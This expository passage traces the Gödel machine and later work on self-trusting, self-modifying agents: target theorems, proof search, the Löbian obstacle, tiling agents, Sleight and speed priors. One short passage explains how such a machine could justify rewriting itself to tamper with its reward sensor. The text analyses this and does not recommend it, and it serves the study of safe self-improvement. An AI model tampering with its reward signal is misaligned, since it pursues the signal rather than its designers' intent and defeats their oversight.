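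Steunebrink points out that automated reasoning normally assumes that the data stay the same during the reasoning, which is false when the data include the reasoner's own internal state. For instance, the address of the current instruction changes many times while a routine is reading it. So state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits could change before it has finished reading them, and does nothing if they could. A technique can sometimes still deduce such values from the code, but others remain unknown. Schmidhuber compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which a measurement can disturb the quantity it measures.

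### The target theorem

The search ends when a technique proves a target theorem, which has the form

$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]\;>\;u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]$$

The symbol ⊕ means that *switchbit* has the stated value at time $t_1$ and the rest of the memory is as it will actually be then. In words, the expected reward from $t_1$ onwards is higher if the machine switches to the current *switchprog* at $t_1$ than if it keeps its current software.

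Comparing two states that differ in a single bit avoids a problem that a plain "if" would create. In a deterministic machine, the present state already determines whether *switchbit* will be 1 at $t_1$. If it will be 0, then in ordinary logic any statement of the form "if *switchbit* is 1, then the reward is a billion" is true, because its first half is false.

The time $t_1$ has to lie slightly in the future, because finishing the proof and making the switch both take time. A technique would typically first prove a prediction, for example that *switchprog* and p will still have certain contents at $t_1$, and then prove what follows from each value of *switchbit*. From there, the machine proceeds as follows:

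1. The technique calls check(), which tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the form of a target theorem. If it does not, the search continues.
2. Next, check() works out whether it can still set *switchbit* before $t_1$. If not, the search continues.
3. It sets *switchbit* to 1.
4. It watches the clock until $t_1$ has passed.
5. It hands control to *switchprog*, which rewrites whatever it was written to rewrite.

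Suppose the theorem is about cycle 5,002,000 and steps 1 to 3 take 800 cycles. If the machine completes the proof in cycle 5,000,000, it switches. If it completes the same proof only in cycle 5,001,900, too few cycles remain for the steps, and it needs a new proof about a later cycle.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

The machine acts on the first target theorem it proves, although a little more searching might have found a better change. Schmidhuber defends this apparently greedy strategy with his Global Optimality Theorem. It states that, if the axioms are consistent, executing a *switchprog* because of a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

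The proof follows from what *switchbit* = 0 means. If the machine does not switch, p keeps running, and p includes the searcher. The utility of not switching therefore accounts for every *switchprog* the searcher would find later and the time needed to find it. If any of them were worth waiting for, not switching would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

The argument is correct, but it does little more than spell out the target theorem. The important part is that Schmidhuber defined the alternative to switching as continuing the present search. The theorem shows that switching is better than continuing that search. This is much weaker than showing that the new code is the best possible.

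For example, suppose the present software would earn a further 10 units of reward, program A would earn 20 and program B would earn 1,000. If the searcher would not find a proof in favour of B before the machine's life ends, continuing to search with the present software is worth 10. The machine can then switch to A, which counts as globally optimal even though B would earn fifty times as much. A poor searcher makes this standard easier to meet because it makes waiting less valuable. Schmidhuber's 2009 article accordingly describes the chosen change as the best one relative to the available resources and the initial search strategy.

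The axioms must also be true, not just consistent, for the theorem's comparison to hold in the real world. An axiom stating that a certain button gives a reward is consistent even if the button gives nothing, and a proof that relies on it may lead to a harmful change.

Schmidhuber claims that the machine will never get worse than its initial strategy, but that strategy includes the searcher, which takes part of the time from the first cycle onward. If the searcher gets half the time and never proves anything, the solver runs at half the speed it would alone. The guarantee is also about expected reward, so a change that was expected to help can still turn out badly.

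Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. This allows more changes, including some that bring no improvement.

### An example with a lever

Schmidhuber argues that proving a target theorem can be easy, although the proof has to take account of everything the unmodified machine might do later. His example is a machine whose initial solver is AIXItl, which has a very long setup phase. The setup time doesn't affect asymptotic optimality, but it matters when the utility function adds up reward.

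For example, suppose the machine runs for $10^{12}$ cycles and the setup takes $10^{15}$. Pressing a lever gives the machine 1 unit of reward per cycle, and nothing gives more. The axioms include both facts. By the end of the run, the solver will have completed at most 0.1 percent of its setup and received no reward.

Now suppose that after $10^{11}$ cycles a proof technique has written a *switchprog* that abandons the setup and presses the lever for ever. Making the switch takes 1,000 cycles. If the machine doesn't switch, the searcher has to begin another proof from nothing, and needs at least 2,000 cycles to complete it and act on it. With 900 billion cycles left, the possible outcomes are:

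| Course of events | Remaining reward |
|---|---|
| Switch to the lever program now | 899,999,999,000 |
| Carry on, and make some other change later | At most 899,999,998,000 |
| Carry on, and never change | 0 |

Switching now is better by at least 1,000 units in either case. The proof uses only the facts that AIXItl's setup takes longer than the machine's lifetime, that no cycle can give a reward above 1, and that another change would take longer than this one. It need not establish what AIXItl would do after its setup or which other programs the searcher would find. Schmidhuber notes that to prove a target theorem, the machine must establish which utility is higher, but not the value of either.

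The simple comparison depends on the figure of 2,000 cycles. If the searcher could make another change within 500 cycles, that change might earn more than the present one, and the comparison would no longer prove anything.

The proof is also short because the axioms set an upper limit on reward. Suppose they allowed for an undiscovered second lever that gives a reward of 2 per cycle. Carrying on might then lead to a program that finds this lever and collects almost twice as much reward. To justify pressing the first lever, the machine would have to prove that such a discovery is too unlikely or too slow, or that the new program could still make it. Most real environments are more like this second case, and Schmidhuber admits that one usually doesn't know in advance whether a given solver can be provably improved.

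### Small changes and large ones

Schmidhuber expects limited changes to be easier to justify than complete rewrites. If a new subroutine makes the searcher twice as fast and takes negligible time to install, the benefit may be easy to prove. The machine might also change only how the scheduler divides time, or make the solver run experiments because the information is worth more than the resources needed to get it.

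In another example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. It can make this one change and work out the route and the next day's plans later.

Larger changes are also possible. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware. In the world with the single lever, further thinking is useless, so the new program could delete the searcher.

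### Finding the first proof

The Gödel machine can start with any method of searching for proofs. Schmidhuber suggests Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies Levin search to proof techniques. Each technique w has a prior probability P(w), for example $2^{-\ell(w)}$ for a technique of ℓ(w) bits. In phase i, BIOPS runs every technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^iP(w)$ steps, then undoes the technique's changes to the reserved memory. A technique that proves a target theorem in time calls check(), which interrupts the search.

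The search time in Hutter search and AIXItl depends on the length of the proof, while in BIOPS it depends on the length of the program that writes the proof. If a proof is 10,000 bits long but so repetitive that a 40-bit program can write it, going through all proofs would take more than $2^{10{,}000}$ steps. BIOPS would need $2^{40}$ times that program's run time, up to a small factor.

BIOPS has the same time bound as Levin search. If some technique w always produces a proof of difficulty k within f(k) steps, BIOPS finds one within O(f(k)/P(w)) steps. Proof techniques can read the clock and the latest inputs, so the same technique may succeed at one time and fail at another. The bound covers only techniques that work whenever they start, for instance because they read the clock and choose a suitable $t_1$.

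This guarantee is again asymptotic, with the large constant factor 1/P(w) that Schmidhuber had criticized in Levin search. He replies that the proofs can take constant factors into account because they can be about actual reward, so the machine can replace BIOPS with something faster once it has proved that doing so would increase its reward. But BIOPS still has to find the first such proof within the machine's lifetime.

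The lever example shows how tight this restriction is. Even if BIOPS had all of the first $10^{11}$ cycles, it could not be sure of completing any phase beyond 34. In phase 34, a technique of 24 bits gets $2^{10}$ steps. If writing the proof takes about 1,000 steps, the technique can be no longer than 24 bits, or three characters of text. Within that length, it would have to select the axioms, apply the rules, supply the lever program and call check(). This is impossible in a general-purpose language, but it may be possible in a language whose single instructions perform large parts of the task.

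Schmidhuber recommends a language with suitable instructions and a convenient formal notation. He also suggests adding useful theorems about the searcher's own performance to the axioms, so that the machine does not have to prove them. A teacher could also supply theorems while the machine is running, if the axioms state that certain marked inputs are true. He warns that this may be dangerous. A single false theorem could justify a harmful change, and one that contradicts the axioms would make every target theorem provable.

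### Using OOPS for later proofs

The first change may remove BIOPS. If BIOPS remains, the machine can use OOPS, treating the search for each further target theorem as the next task in a series. OOPS freezes the technique that wrote the last successful proof rather than the proof, because a target theorem about a past time is no longer useful, while the technique can read the present state and write a new proof. A technique that has proved a faster sorting routine worth installing might, with a small addition, do the same for a faster arithmetic routine.

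According to Schmidhuber, the factor of 8 for OOPS also applies to the search for proofs. As in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the benefit depends on whether successive tasks resemble each other.

### Improvements without a proof

The main limitation, which Schmidhuber states, is that the machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and some of these may be target theorems. One can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. A real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for its memory or its remaining life.

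Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for all programs, any nontrivial question about what they compute, such as whether they ever print a 1. Taken to the extreme, this would mean that a Gödel machine could prove only trivial improvements. Schmidhuber answers that Rice's theorem is about deciding a question for infinitely many programs, and that a lot of respected work in computer science consists of proofs about particular programs. He adds that a Gödel machine with a limited life has to deal with only a limited number of events.

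This answer makes the problem solvable in principle, but most of the difficulty remains. A computer can always determine whether a program will earn a reward within a trillion cycles by running it for that long. But a machine that runs for only a trillion cycles would have no time left to use the result.

Another difficulty is that some problems have no fastest program, as Blum's speed-up theorem shows. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, but Blum also proved that no general procedure can derive the faster program from the slower one. A machine may have no way to find a faster program or to prove that it has found one. However, the speed-up may begin only with very large inputs, so it may not matter to a machine with a limited lifetime.

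*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an ideal Gödel machine with unlimited time would miss. The paper gives a program a score of 1 if it halts and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is then an improvement if q scores 1 and p scores 0. Running q will eventually confirm its score, but if p runs for ever, running it will never confirm that its score is 0.

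If a proof system proved every true improvement of this kind and no false ones, working through its proofs would identify every program that never prints 1, which would solve the halting problem. So the system must miss some improvements, and it must miss infinitely many because a finite number could be added as axioms.

Giving up proofs does not remove this limit. Moser and colleagues also proved, and checked in the proof language Lean, that no automatic test that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other change. For any such test, they construct a program that runs the test on itself and then makes the verdict wrong by printing 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The Gödel machine avoids accepting bad changes, but it misses many good ones as a result.

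Schmidhuber is not worried by these limits, because he thinks humans cannot do much either when no proof of an improvement exists. But engineers routinely adopt unproven changes that have done well in tests, and most improvements to software have come about this way.

### Uncertainty

Schmidhuber rejects the common objection that formal proofs have no place in an uncertain world, since mathematicians routinely prove theorems about chance. The target theorem compares expected rewards, so the machine does not have to prove that a change will certainly increase its reward. A typical intermediate theorem might state that if certain memory and input bits have certain values, a particular input pattern will appear within the next 15,597 cycles with a probability above 99.8 percent. The axioms describing the hardware can also be probabilistic, and Schmidhuber considers this version the most realistic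 because real computers make errors.

A Gödel machine can therefore use tests. It can try a new routine, record the results with state2theorem, and prove that the routine's expected reward is higher given those results. But the proof needs an axiom that connects past results with future ones. A thousand rewarded presses of a lever imply nothing about the next press unless the environment axioms make it likely that the pattern will continue. The quality of these decisions thus depends on the prior that the designer supplies. A broad prior such as Solomonoff's makes few assumptions about the environment, but it makes expected rewards very hard to calculate or prove anything about. A narrow prior makes proofs easier but is more likely to be wrong about the environment.

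### Later changes and changes of goal

In a lecture for Serious Science, Schmidhuber addresses another objection himself. The target theorem seems to be about only the first change, which may replace the searcher, so nothing seems to prevent the new searcher from later making a destructive change. He answers that the utility of switching covers the machine's whole remaining life, including all later changes that the new software will make. A change that led to a destructive one would have a lower utility, so the machine could not prove a target theorem for it as long as its axioms were true.

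Many schemes for self-improvement have one level that learns, a second that improves the learning, a third that improves the second, and so on. In the Gödel machine, according to Schmidhuber, a single proof covers all of these levels. This makes the definition very simple but moves the difficulty into the proof. If the new software will also act on proofs, the present software has to prove in advance that those proofs will lead to good changes, which runs into the difficulty now known as the Löbian obstacle.

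The utility function is part of the software, so the machine can change that too. Schmidhuber argues that it would not adopt a bogus function that gives enormous rewards for doing nothing, because it evaluates every change by its present utility function. In the lever example, a new function might assign a million units to each press. Each press would still be worth 1 under the present function, so the change would gain nothing and would waste the time needed to install it. The machine can change its goal only if doing so serves the old goal, for example because the new function leads to the same decisions and is quicker to calculate.

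This protects the utility function as the designer wrote it, even if it does not capture what the designer wanted. If u sums the signals from a reward sensor, and the machine can prove that tampering with the sensor would produce more of them, then rewriting itself to tamper with the sensor satisfies the target theorem.

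## Self-trust and attempts to build a Gödel machine, 2009 to 2016

Before a Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, it must prove that the new searcher will lead to good changes. Those changes will depend on proofs that nobody has found yet, so the machine must show that such proofs are reliable in general. It cannot do this in the obvious way, by proving that whatever its formal system proves is true, because Löb's theorem (1955) implies that no consistent system can prove this about itself.

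Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents*. In the paper, an agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same.

During the same years, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber were trying to build a Gödel machine at IDSIA. By October 2013 they had a working interpreter for programs that inspect and change themselves, but they had not finished the machine.

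### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The logician Martin Löb proved that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

The formula in brackets means that φ is true if T proves it. According to the theorem, T can prove this formula only for statements φ that it proves anyway. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, for example, the formula means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem already showed that T cannot prove this.

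Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and form a second system by adding the axiom "φ is false" to T. The second system proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction, so the second system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. The second system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

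### Two generations of code

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show how the theorem affects a simple self-modifying agent. The agent has a fallback, a default action such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester can propose another action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

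If the designers believe what T proves, they can be confident that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, without having to trust the suggester.

Now suppose that the proposed action is to install a second generation of the agent, which has a better suggester but still uses T. Let the first generation's fallback be worth 10 units of utility. To approve the change, the first generation needs a proof that the second will be worth at least 10. The natural proof has four steps:

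1. The second generation's own fallback is worth at least 10.
2. The second generation will depart from this fallback only if T proves that the alternative is at least as good. This follows from its code.
3. If T proves that an alternative is at least as good, then it is.
4. The second generation is therefore worth at least 10.

The third step causes the trouble. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an action a of the second generation, and f for its fallback. The step then requires T to prove, for every action a,

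$$\Box\bigl[EU(a)\ge EU(f)\bigr]\to EU(a)\ge EU(f)$$

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for an action only if it also proves outright that the action is at least as good as the fallback f. To prove it for every action, T would have to prove that no action is worse than f, which is normally false. The first generation therefore cannot complete the argument, although its designers used the same reasoning to justify building it.

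*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers successors far more intelligent than the agent that creates them. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent being will do. If he is right, the first generation cannot avoid the general claim by working out what such a successor will do in each situation. An agent that could calculate all its successor's choices in advance would also have little reason to build it.

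### The procrastination paradox

Adding the missing step to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a certain button to be pressed, no matter when. In each cycle, the agent can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves its code and situation unchanged.

If the agent may assume that its future proofs will be correct, it can reason that in the next cycle it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent concludes that it is acceptable to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies in every cycle, so the agent never presses the button.

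An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button at once. In this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake. A remedy for the obstacle must let agents approve safe rewrites without letting them postpone their task forever.

### Which rewrites escape

The obstacle affects a Gödel machine's new software if that software will keep acting on proofs in the same system. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it also affects the present software, because the target theorem compares switching with continuing the present search. The machine cannot prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, so the present search might find a "proof" in favour of the best possible program. Since the machine cannot rule this out, they conclude that it cannot prove any change strictly better than continuing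 the search.

That conclusion is too strong for some of Schmidhuber's examples. In the lever example, no cycle can bring more than 1 unit of reward, and any other change would come at least 1,000 cycles later. These limits apply even if the present searcher finds the best possible program by luck, so comparing it with the new program doesn't require trusting its future proofs. The new program contains no searcher, so it has no future proofs to trust.

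A faster subroutine with identical output can escape too, if it belongs to the solver. Suppose the solver earns a unit of reward for each list it sorts, and a new routine sorts lists twice as fast. If the machine can prove that the searcher will go through the same steps with either routine, any later rewrite will happen at the same time in both cases. The effects of that rewrite cancel out of the comparison, so the machine does not have to know whether the rewrite is good. The new routine scores higher because the solver earns more reward before the rewrite.

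Speeding up part of the searcher, as Schmidhuber suggests, is harder to justify, even if the faster searcher would find the same proofs. Finding the next rewrite sooner helps only if that rewrite is good. If the axioms allowed a proof of a false target theorem, a faster searcher would reach the harmful change earlier. To exclude this, the machine needs either general trust in its own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out, or specific facts about what the searcher will find.

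Schmidhuber's claim that a single proof covers all levels of self-improvement does not answer the objection, because Löb's theorem makes it doubtful that the machine could find such a proof for a new searcher. This obstacle is consistent with the Global Optimality Theorem, which applies only to changes for which the machine has found a proof, but it gives reason to doubt that the machine would repeatedly improve its own searcher.

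Schmidhuber also lets the machine modify its axioms, for example by adding theorems it has derived from them. These theorems can shorten later proofs, but they cannot include the missing step, because the machine cannot derive it.

A limited lifetime offers another possible way around the problem, since the machine can only use proofs up to some length n. For any fixed n, a consistent system can prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Checking every candidate in turn would establish this, but the resulting proof would be exponentially long. In the 1980s, the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that there are far shorter proofs, whose length grows only as a power of n. This limited form of self-trust is compatible with Löb's theorem. However, the machine would still have to find such a proof and use it to prove that its rewrites are good, and nobody has shown that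 a Gödel machine could do this in the time it has.

### Successors with other systems

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. A common assumption about very large infinite sets implies that all these systems are consistent. But after seven rewrites the agent uses $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor this way, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

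The countdown is a smaller problem for an agent with a known lifetime. A description of $T_{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ is only slightly longer than one of $T_7$, so the designer could allow for as many rewrites as the agent has cycles. This is only a partial solution for a Gödel machine. A machine that uses $T_7$ can rely on the proofs of a successor that uses $T_6$, but it must also compare that successor with its present software, which uses $T_7$.

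A more promising remedy restricts what the agent has to trust. In 2013 Benja Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable about one type of statement. Such a statement says that something holds at every time, where a computer can check whether it holds at any given time. An example is "for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t", if a program can calculate what happens in the environment. Each rewrite now moves the agent up the sequence instead of down, so it can justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

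Comparisons of total reward fit this pattern if later rewards count for less. Suppose each cycle's reward is between 0 and 1, and the cycles have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten cycles, an agent can earn at most 1/1,024 more. A new plan is then at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for every pair of times, the new plan's reward up to the first time plus the most it could still earn is at least the fallback's reward up to the second time. A computer can check each pair if it can calculate the expected rewards.

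The goal of getting a button pressed eventually does not have this form. However long the button stays untouched, somebody might still press it, so no observation can refute the claim that it will be pressed. The restriction therefore also blocks the argument for endless delay, but it excludes goals of this kind.

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar, implements a related method in the proof assistant HOL4. It adds a rule that lets HOL4 conclude φ from a proof that φ is provable. The rule depends on an extra assumption about infinite sets, and repeated use by successive systems requires an infinite series of such assumptions. The implementation shows that a computer can carry out this reasoning, but it still requires a stronger assumption at the start.

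### Trust in degrees

Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post by Yudkowsky, introduced a proposal by Paul Christiano. Christiano aimed to define a function P that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement, including statements about P itself. Whenever P gives a statement a probability strictly between two numbers a and b, it should give probability 1 to the claim that the statement's probability lies between a and b.

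To see how this avoids a contradiction, let Q be the sentence "P gives Q a probability below one half."

- If P gave Q less than one half, P would be certain of that fact. Q states that fact, so P would have to give Q a probability of 1.
- If P gave Q more than one half, P would be certain that Q is false and would have to give it a probability of 0.
- The only remaining possibility is exactly one half. P can then be certain that the probability of Q lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half, but it remains undecided about whether the probability is below one half.

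Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved that such an assignment exists. P represents its own values to any desired accuracy short of perfect. But their proof does not provide a program that calculates P, and Fallenstein showed in 2014 that agents using this approach still face the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Schmidhuber's version of the Gödel machine for error-prone hardware also treats every theorem as true only with some probability. He notes that this avoids certain consistency problems, because a wrong prediction does not contradict the axioms if its probability was below 1. This does not by itself avoid the Löbian obstacle, because if the machine derives its probabilities in a formal system, Löb's theorem still applies to what that system can prove about its own proofs.

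In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the method comes to trust its later judgments. Roughly speaking, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability exceeding 90 percent, is at least about 90 percent.

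This is close to the self-trust that formal systems lack, and unlike Christiano's proposal it comes with an algorithm. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. A Gödel machine acts once on each rewrite and may not survive a mistake. The theorems are also about beliefs and do not prove that an agent acting on those beliefs would choose to preserve itself.

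Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address this last question in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but add that he did not prove that any such agent tiles. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, and study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its latest information.

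A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the paper's assumption about how well an agent knows which future actions will be best. If this knowledge has an error of ε, the agent can be sure only that no self-modification is better than keeping its present policy by more than ε. For the agent to tile, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together. The follow-up does not show that this happens.

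### How much the obstacle matters in practice

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle matters beyond systems that choose actions by formal proof, which are rare in modern AI. They accept that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But source code is a formal object, and they think an AI is likely to use some kind of logic whenever it needs to be very confident about a future version's code. They also expect similar problems to arise without proofs, and cite the procrastination paradox in Christiano's probabilistic system as an example.

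The second argument is less secure than the first. In 2016 a reviewer for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described MIRI as believing that obstructions to proof would also obstruct practical reasoners, though according to a response in the same document, this summary is not quite accurate. The results from 2025 suggest that at least some of the difficulty disappears when agents weigh probabilities, but they depend on assumptions about an agent's knowledge of itself that a real system would have to meet by learning. A Gödel machine as Schmidhuber defined it cannot avoid the obstacle, because it may change itself only after a proof.

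### An interpreter that can inspect itself

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described the first results of their attempt to build the machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* followed in 2012. Their first task was to let the machine read and rewrite its software while that software was running, which most modern programming languages deliberately prevent because it causes errors.

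Steunebrink's solution was Sleight, which he described to Muehlhauser in 2013. Sleight translates programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A running program can inspect and change the virtual machine's internal state, including the values of all variables and the call stack, which lists the procedures that have started but not finished. Sleight also stores all code in variables, so a program has access to its own source code.

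Several processes can run side by side, as the solver and searcher of a Gödel machine must. Each can inspect and modify the others. A process can easily disable itself, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine.

Timing was one of the main problems. Steunebrink gives the example of a machine that works all day and can adjust its internal settings only at 2 a.m. each night. It has access to everything it needs but cannot choose when to use it. Sleight therefore divides its work into very small blocks and lets a process interrupt between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second.

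Another problem is that a program changes its call stack by reading it. By default, Sleight pauses the process being inspected so that its state does not change. It can also resume the process immediately and keep a reference to its changing state, which lets a program observe the effects of its own observation.

Earlier self-inspecting languages, such as 3-Lisp in the 1980s, had used a reflective tower, an endless series of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each is run by the one above. A program can move up one level to change the rules by which it runs. Steunebrink objected that an infinite tower gives the machine's behaviour no foundation, since every level depends on another. This would be a particular problem for a Gödel machine, whose axioms must describe exactly what each instruction does.

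Sleight produces the same effect with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To move up a level, it takes the top state off the stack and continues from there. To move down, it saves the current state on the stack. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". The technique came from earlier languages, and he added the fine-grained interruptions.

### What was still missing

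By October 2013 Steunebrink believed the problem of self-inspection at any time was solved. The group was then working on a description of Sleight's rules that a program running in Sleight could use. The searcher would need this description as its hardware axioms. The rules were extremely simple, but Steunebrink said that theoretical difficulties, such as Löb's theorem, might remain.

Nobody yet knew how well existing theorem provers could prove statements about running code that included the prover itself and had limited time and memory. Michael Zhang, then a doctoral student in Toronto, writes in notes on the Gödel machine that the searcher is the hard part and the solver is little more than a starting point. Sleight gave a searcher something to inspect and a safe way to change it, but did not make proofs about expected reward any easier to find.

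Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it, and wait for it to become highly intelligent. He thought developers might have to teach an AI system over a long period, test it as schools test children, and correct it where necessary. He did not say in the interview that the project had failed, or identify any single obstacle that stopped it.

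### From proof to experience

Steunebrink was already working on a system of this kind, called AERA, with Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Eric Nivel, the main developer of its programming platform. AERA was part of the EU-funded project HumanObs. It starts from a small "seed" program and builds models of itself and its environment from experience. Its designers set limits on how it may grow.

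*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2013 report by Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink, Schmidhuber and others, described a prototype that learned to converse with a person, using speech and gestures, by observing people do so. The Gödel machine project had no comparable result. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was hedging his bets by working on both approaches.

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber explain why they prefer experience to proof. They argue that researchers on self-improvement usually start with an agent and a proposed change, and ask whether the agent can prove that the change is safe and beneficial. This leaves out where the proposal comes from and how to build an agent that can evaluate it. They propose a class of systems called experience-based AI, and shift the main question from proof to education, meaning what to teach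 a growing system and how to test whether it has understood.

The criticism applies directly to the Gödel machine. Its definition specifies in detail when to accept a *switchprog*, but leaves finding a good one to a search whose running time grows exponentially with the number of bits. A system that learns from experience can make small changes long before anyone could prove their value. But it gives up the guarantee, because a change that has worked so far may still do harm in a new situation.

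Steunebrink kept some formal reasoning in his later work. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe Holon, a system intended to infer the properties of a whole from those of its parts. They argue that such a system must be able to determine whether a change preserves a desired property, and they consider this ability important for safety. Holon combines symbolic and numerical methods for this purpose.

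## What speed priors can predict and what they cost to compute, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Filan and colleagues gave the first general results on how well the Speed Prior predicts ordinary data and how long it takes to compute. They also proposed a variant with a stronger guarantee for random data, but the best known method for computing it takes far longer. Research in cryptography has since explained why long computation times are hard to avoid. If one-way functions exist, as almost all modern encryption assumes, no efficient algorithm can predict everything that efficient algorithms can generate.

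### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber defined his prior, here called $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, through the phases of FAST, the algorithm that runs all programs for longer and longer. Filan and colleagues replaced the phases with a single sum over programs:

$$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. The two sides differ by at most a factor of two. A program of ℓ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps in phase i, so it first prints x in phase $\lceil \ell+\log_2 t \rceil$. That phase has a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}/t$, and all later phases together add the same amount. Multiplying by the program's own weight of $2^{-\ell}$ gives $2^{-2\ell}/t$, up to the factor of two.

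The variant penalizes length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

$S_{Kt}$ takes its name from Levin's Kt complexity, because it gives each program a weight of $2^{-(\text{length} + \log \text{run time})}$. It also satisfies the weaker form of Schmidhuber's postulate, which requires that all strings that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a total probability of at most $1/t$.

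The priors can give the most weight to different programs. Suppose program A is 100 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps to print the data so far, while program B is 120 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Preferred program |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-120}$ | A, by a factor of about a million |
| $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | $2^{-240}$ | $2^{-250}$ | A, by a factor of 1,024 |
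| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-130}$ | B, by a factor of 1,024 |

B is $2^{30}$ times faster than A but 20 bits longer. Under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, the extra bits reduce B's weight by a factor of $2^{40}$, which outweighs the gain in speed. Under $S_{Kt}$, they reduce it by a factor of only $2^{20}$, so B gets more weight than A.

### A loss bound for $S_{Kt}$

The main theorem of 2016 applies to every source μ whose probabilities a program can calculate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps for a string of n bits stays below some fixed power of n, such as $n^3$. Biased coins qualify, as do many standard statistical models. For such a source, the expected loss of the predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$ satisfies

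$$L_n^{S_{Kt}}-L_n^{\mu}\le 2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

This is Hutter's bound for M with $D_n$ in place of the constant $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Since $L_n^{\mu}$ is at most n, the extra loss is at most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, which grows more slowly than n.

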